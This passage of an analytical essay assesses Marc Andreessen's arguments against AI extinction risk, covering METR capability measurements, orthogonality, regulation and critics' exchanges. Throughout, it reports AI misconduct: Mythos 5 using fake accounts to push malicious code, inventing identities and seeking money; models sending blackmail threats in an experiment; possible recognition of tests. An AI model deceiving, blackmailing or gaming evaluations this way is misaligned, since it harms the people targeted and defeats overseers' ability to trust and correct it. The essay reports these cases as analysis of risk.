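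Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The thresholds can be specific. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, counts AI's ability to improve itself as "critical" if AI makes a new generation of models possible in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

The Alignment Research Center's testing team later became METR, whose researchers introduced a general measure of AI ability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon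 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon was doubling every four months in METR's original measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

They also warned in the full title of their report that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". A time horizon is easiest to establish when a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for much of research. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America mentions one in which models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A time horizon also measures only what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do.

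METR has tried to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, which matters because a large enough speed-up could leave people little time to notice a problem and react. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's estimate for Anthropic is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. The baseline differs from OpenAI's, so the estimate can't be compared directly with a fivefold threshold. Outsiders also can't check it fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anyone who wants testable claims has good reason to object to those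 redactions.

Tests of inclination can also give some warning of danger, but they are even less reliable. Before the incidents came to light, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 behaved roughly like an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and was better aligned than other developers' models. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Newer models do better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models have become better at recognizing tests.

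The last part of the extinction argument remains untested. No experiment has shown a model that keeps a harmful aim of its own from one task to the next and defends it against correction, or one that could defeat a determined human effort to stop it. In July 2026 AISI shut down every run within about an hour of the first alert, and a volunteer had already rejected the malicious code. Extinction depends on whether people could do the same against a system more capable than they are, and Yudkowsky says nobody would get to repeat that experiment.

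## How Andreessen and his allies have answered

Andreessen spent much of the summer of 2023 defending his essay on podcasts, often with people who already agreed with him. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he argued to his business partner that the free market should decide the future of AI. In Moment of Zen's *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he talked for an hour with the founder of an AI database company. They spent about two minutes on "hysteria, paranoia, doomerism" and four on nuclear power and the precautionary principle, the rule that people should prove a technology safe before they use it. Then they moved on to China and the market. On EconTalk's *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued to Russ Roberts that people who fear extinction from AI are wildly overreacting. He also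 debated Sam Harris, who had warned for years that people could lose control of a superhuman AI.

Ben Thompson of Stratechery also mostly agreed with Andreessen, but he raised the arguments for existential risk one at a time, and Andreessen's answers went well beyond what he had written in the essay.

### Paperclips and moral reasoning

Thompson first suggested that chimpanzees might once have told each other not to worry about the cleverer humans, and noted that they now live in zoos. Andreessen repeated his point that machines did not evolve. Thompson then asked about harm that nobody intends, as in Bostrom's paperclip example.

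Andreessen said the paperclip example contains a logical fallacy because it requires the machine to be a genius that can evade every control, build its own chips and manipulate people, yet "so stupid that all it wants to do is make paperclips". He argued that a mind clever enough to turn the world into paperclips would not decide that nothing else matters. His opponents call the idea he was rejecting orthogonality, and he called it a sleight of hand.

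Here Andreessen replies to an argument he had left out of the essay, but he treats an odd goal as a kind of stupidity. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at reaching goals, so a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has made no mistake in its reasoning. A grandmaster who cares about little except chess isn't bad at thinking. Andreessen would have a stronger argument if he said that such a machine is possible but unlikely, because systems that learn from human writing will pick up human concerns along with human knowledge. That argument is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which is about what could exist, not which goals training will tend to produce.

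Thompson also noted that Andreessen himself expects a machine to be brilliant in one respect while lacking any will of its own, and asked whether this was "an orthogonality face-off". Andreessen didn't really answer. He compared his opponents' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness and said they had to assume that the machine wouldn't behave in any of the ways one would normally expect. Yet in Aarthi and Sriram's podcast episode *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, where he answered critics of the essay, he said that having sophisticated intentions is "not the same thing as having sophisticated capabilities". That is very close to orthogonality, which he relies on when he says that a brilliant machine needn't want anything but denies when someone suggests that it might want something foolish.

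Andreessen argued against the paperclip machine by pointing out that chatbots can already reason about morality. He told Thompson that his opponents say the machine will be incapable of this, and that anyone can disprove them by having a moral argument with GPT or Bard. He made the same point to Aarthi and Sriram. The observation is correct, and it counts against an older picture of AI as a narrow calculator that could never grasp what people care about. But a system can identify the right action without taking it. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, some models noted that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat. Mythos 5 also often attacked in simulations where it could say, if asked, that real people would be harmed.

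Thompson offered his own argument for Andreessen's side. He suggested that human drives and emotions come from the older parts of the brain, while the neocortex evolved later and supplies intelligence. AI might then be like a neocortex without the older parts. This is a better argument than the toaster comparison because it explains how something could be very intelligent and still want nothing. It is less clear whether it fits current AI, because developers train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and persistence at a task can have much the same effect as a drive.

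### What would change his mind

Andreessen told Thompson that he approaches the question as an engineer. He said AI is math and code, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and anyone can buy a textbook that explains it. He had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he called the doomers' catechism, and thought it contained speculation about the next several billion years and nothing that resembled engineering.

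The textbooks explain how to train and run a model, but engineers have to test a particular model to find out what it has learned. After further training on flawed computer code, for example, GPT-4o could produce answers recommending that AI enslave humans.

Thompson asked Andreessen for a testable hypothesis of his own. Andreessen pointed to the systems already in use and asked, "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" When Thompson mentioned his strange encounter with Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Andreessen laughed and described a favorite cartoon. In it, a monster from outer space can't understand why a human isn't afraid of it, and the human tells it to write an email.

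Later in the interview, Thompson asked whether anything could change his mind. Andreessen said he would reconsider if the machine suddenly began to do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do." For example, it might build its own chip plants or a fusion generator, or hire a hitman to kill him and leave a money trail. He was partly joking, but the examples still show what he would count as evidence. Mythos 5 has met some of these conditions in a small way by inventing identities and looking for money. Andreessen could answer that it was carrying out an assigned task and had not "decided" on one, but the same is true of Bostrom's machine.

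An AI with its own power supply and chip factory would be very hard to stop, so signs like these would come too late to be a useful warning. Andreessen answered that people learn to manage a technology by trial and error. They build it, test it, find the risks and then find ways to contain them, he said, and if they had applied the precautionary principle to fire or the wheel, everyone would be poorer. Thompson added that fear of nuclear power had deprived the world of abundant clean energy.

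Here Andreessen comes closest to answering Yudkowsky's argument that there may be no second try. The record he cites is impressive, but it covers technologies whose failures people survived and could learn from. It is good evidence that gradual testing works while systems are weak enough to correct. Yudkowsky's claim is about systems that are too powerful to correct, and Andreessen didn't tell Thompson why the method would still work for those.

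### When a motive counts

In the essay, Andreessen attributed his opponents' warnings to vanity, money and membership of a cult. One defense is that the public can't follow the technical arguments and has to decide whom to trust, and motives matter to that decision.

A bad motive can make someone's warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Andreessen therefore needed some other reason to call the danger from AI unreal. Suppose a scientist would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of danger should move to 50% on hearing the warning, since 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2. If the scientist's salary instead depends on alarming people, and he would give the warning 90% of the time either way, the listener should stay at 20%.

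Unlike testimony, an argument has steps the listener can check. Being vain or being paid would not change the strength of Hinton's point that control is useful for almost any goal. The Center for AI Safety's statement, however, relies on its signatories' reputations, so Andreessen was entitled to ask why they signed.

Andreessen gave a better reason to doubt scientists such as Hinton when he told Stratechery that inventors often have terrible judgment outside their own subject. He cited nuclear physicists who were good at physics and "catastrophically bad at predicting societal impact". That is a sensible warning about Hinton's views on regulation, but it has less force against his views on whether a neural network could form subgoals, which is a question within his field.

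Thompson asked whether people might say the same of the man who built Netscape. Andreessen replied that he is only one voice among many and, unlike the doomsayers, isn't making sweeping forecasts. He borrowed the economist Thomas Sowell's distinction between "unconstrained" people, who expect to transform society all at once, and "constrained" people, who proceed humbly and step by step, and he put himself in the second group. Thompson pointed out that he seemed quite unconstrained about the benefits. Andreessen said he expects those to arrive step by step too. That reply addresses how fast the benefits will come but not how large they will be, and he had just told Thompson that AI might be the most important advance since fire.

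Andreessen's word deserves as much skepticism as that of the people he criticizes. His firm invests in AI, and he told Thompson that people who run or fund companies face consequences for what they say, so he waits until his message is "palatable for the people who rely on me". He would probably say in public that AI is safe whether or not it was, so his saying it is weak evidence. In the standard disclaimer under his conversation with Casado, the firm also notes that some of its information comes from companies it has funded. None of this affects whether his argument about evolution or his complaint about paperclips is right, so people have to judge both by their content.

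### Arguing with a cult

A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's reply to the essay offered another defense, writing that Andreessen gives no arguments because he thinks he is dealing with something like a religious cult, and nobody can argue with one. The reader added that freedom of religion rules out a ban, so all that remains is to say publicly that it is a cult, urge people to avoid it and hope that its members drift away.

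Another reader answered that even if Andreessen could show that everyone who fears AI belongs to a cult, he would still have to show whether AI will kill us, because a cult can hold some true beliefs. The defense also mistakes the audience, since Andreessen was writing for the public and for officials in Washington and Brussels. Most of them belonged to no cult, and clearly explaining why the belief is false would have been the best way to keep them out of one. He also didn't treat argument as impossible, since he argued about the paperclip machine as soon as Thompson raised it a few weeks later.

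Andreessen kept using the cult label. According to a listener's summary of another interview from that summer, *Marc Andreessen on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Be Hugely Beneficial*, he said that the doomsayers meet all the criteria for an apocalyptic cult, including the advocacy of violence.

### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

Defenders of Andreessen can also point out that people worried about AI risk don't always answer their critics. In March 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, published a long, detailed critique of what Yudkowsky had said on a podcast. Yudkowsky commented, "This is kinda long," and asked for the strongest single part as a sample. He also wondered why anyone would respond to unscripted remarks for a lay audience, and suggested that Pope pick an item from *A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's written list of reasons to expect disaster.

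Pope replied that he had done this seven months earlier with item 16, in which Yudkowsky argues from human evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, yet they want other things and use contraception. Yudkowsky expects AI training to miss its target in a similar way. Pope thought the analogy deserved little weight. By his count, his post on item 16 had drawn less than 5% as many comments as the critique of the podcast drew in a day.

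Pope picked a claim about whether current AI improves itself as his strongest point. Yudkowsky said that Pope had misunderstood him, and that he had meant only that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope accepted the correction, added it to his post and explained why he still disagreed. Pope had said he most wanted an answer on evolution, but Yudkowsky didn't give one in that exchange.

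Many readers were angry with Yudkowsky. One wrote that he can't tell people to read long articles before criticizing him and then dismiss someone who has read them, especially when he advocates policies that could lead to war. Others defended him, saying he had already debated his views at length with several well-informed critics and that declining to answer every critique isn't the same as refusing to engage. One reader said the episode had slightly lowered his estimate of the chance of doom, which means he based a judgment about future machines partly on Yudkowsky's manners.

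The complaint against Yudkowsky is partly fair, but rudeness from Andreessen's opponents wouldn't make his omission any smaller. About eleven weeks before the essay appeared, Pope, who knew the alignment literature, had published a careful case against reasoning from evolution to AI that Andreessen could have used. Andreessen's central argument also depends on the difference between evolved animals and machines, but he made it without drawing on Pope and in a much weaker form.

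### "Watch their actions, not their words"

Andreessen advised readers to judge the builders who warn about AI by what they do. In late 2026 one of those builders, Anthropic, delayed pretraining its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at six weeks or more.

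A company that only wanted to boast of its importance would have little reason to hold back its main product, so the delay is some evidence against vanity as the motive. How strong that evidence is depends on how much the company gave up, and the effect on safety looks very small. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The six-week delay has such a small effect largely because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime. Someone who shares Andreessen's suspicions could reasonably call this a token gesture.

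But Amodei's actions are fairly consistent with his words. Lifland quotes him as saying that a pause in AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that people can build it safely. Someone who believes this would keep building but slow down a little. These beliefs may be wrong, and Lifland thinks they are. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement, and he expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains, much as he did about Andreessen, that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but hardly argues for it.

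Andreessen's advice to watch people's actions is useful only against those who build the AI they warn about. Lifland and Yudkowsky ask for a halt to AI development and don't run AI companies, so their actions are consistent with their warnings.

### The predicted cartel

Andreessen also predicted that regulation would end up protecting a few large AI companies from startups. A year later, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to startups.

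The first American state laws on frontier AI don't fit the prediction well, because they mostly burden large companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Startups below the threshold are exempt from most of these duties.

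It is too early to say that Andreessen was wrong. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, whose effects on the banks took years to appear, and legislators can lower a threshold or add duties. Amodei has now proposed national legislation that goes much further. Mowshowitz lists its principles, which include outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement. An established company asking for costly rules is what Andreessen told readers to expect from a bootlegger. Whether such rules would protect Anthropic depends on whom they cover. Rules for only the most advanced developers would slow the leaders and give their rivals time to catch up, but the rich companies could best afford rules that applied to everyone.

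### Since 2023

Andreessen became more hostile to the subject in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which he published in October 2023. In a section headed "The Enemy", he describes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. The first name he gives it is "existential risk", and others include sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. He adds that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, which is milder than the essay, but he doesn't say what is wrong with the idea of existential risk.

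The manifesto's one argument that bears on the objection is that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, which Andreessen calls a form of murder. Delay does cause harm, and people who want a pause should take that into account. They would reply that extinction would kill everyone, so the comparison depends on how likely extinction is, and Andreessen offers nothing new on that question. His interviewer in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* had yet to find a sentence, "or even a word", in the manifesto that he disagreed with.

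By 2026, interviewers were mostly asking Andreessen about subjects other than AI catastrophe. His June conversation at CSIS was titled "Beyond P(doom)", after the shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe. CSIS wanted to discuss who will bear the costs of AI and whether institutions can absorb the disruption. Andreessen argued that AI's largest effects are still ahead and that many of the biggest obstacles are regulation, policy and infrastructure.

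In April, Andreessen came closer to addressing the old dispute. According to the summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because the world is messy and has eight billion people in it. This is a better argument than his toaster comparison, and events could prove it wrong. It suits questions about jobs and economic growth, where people have to adopt a technology before it changes much. But a model can misbehave during a test, or while helping to design its successor, without being widely adopted. The same conversation covered recent breakthroughs in AI, including self-improvement.
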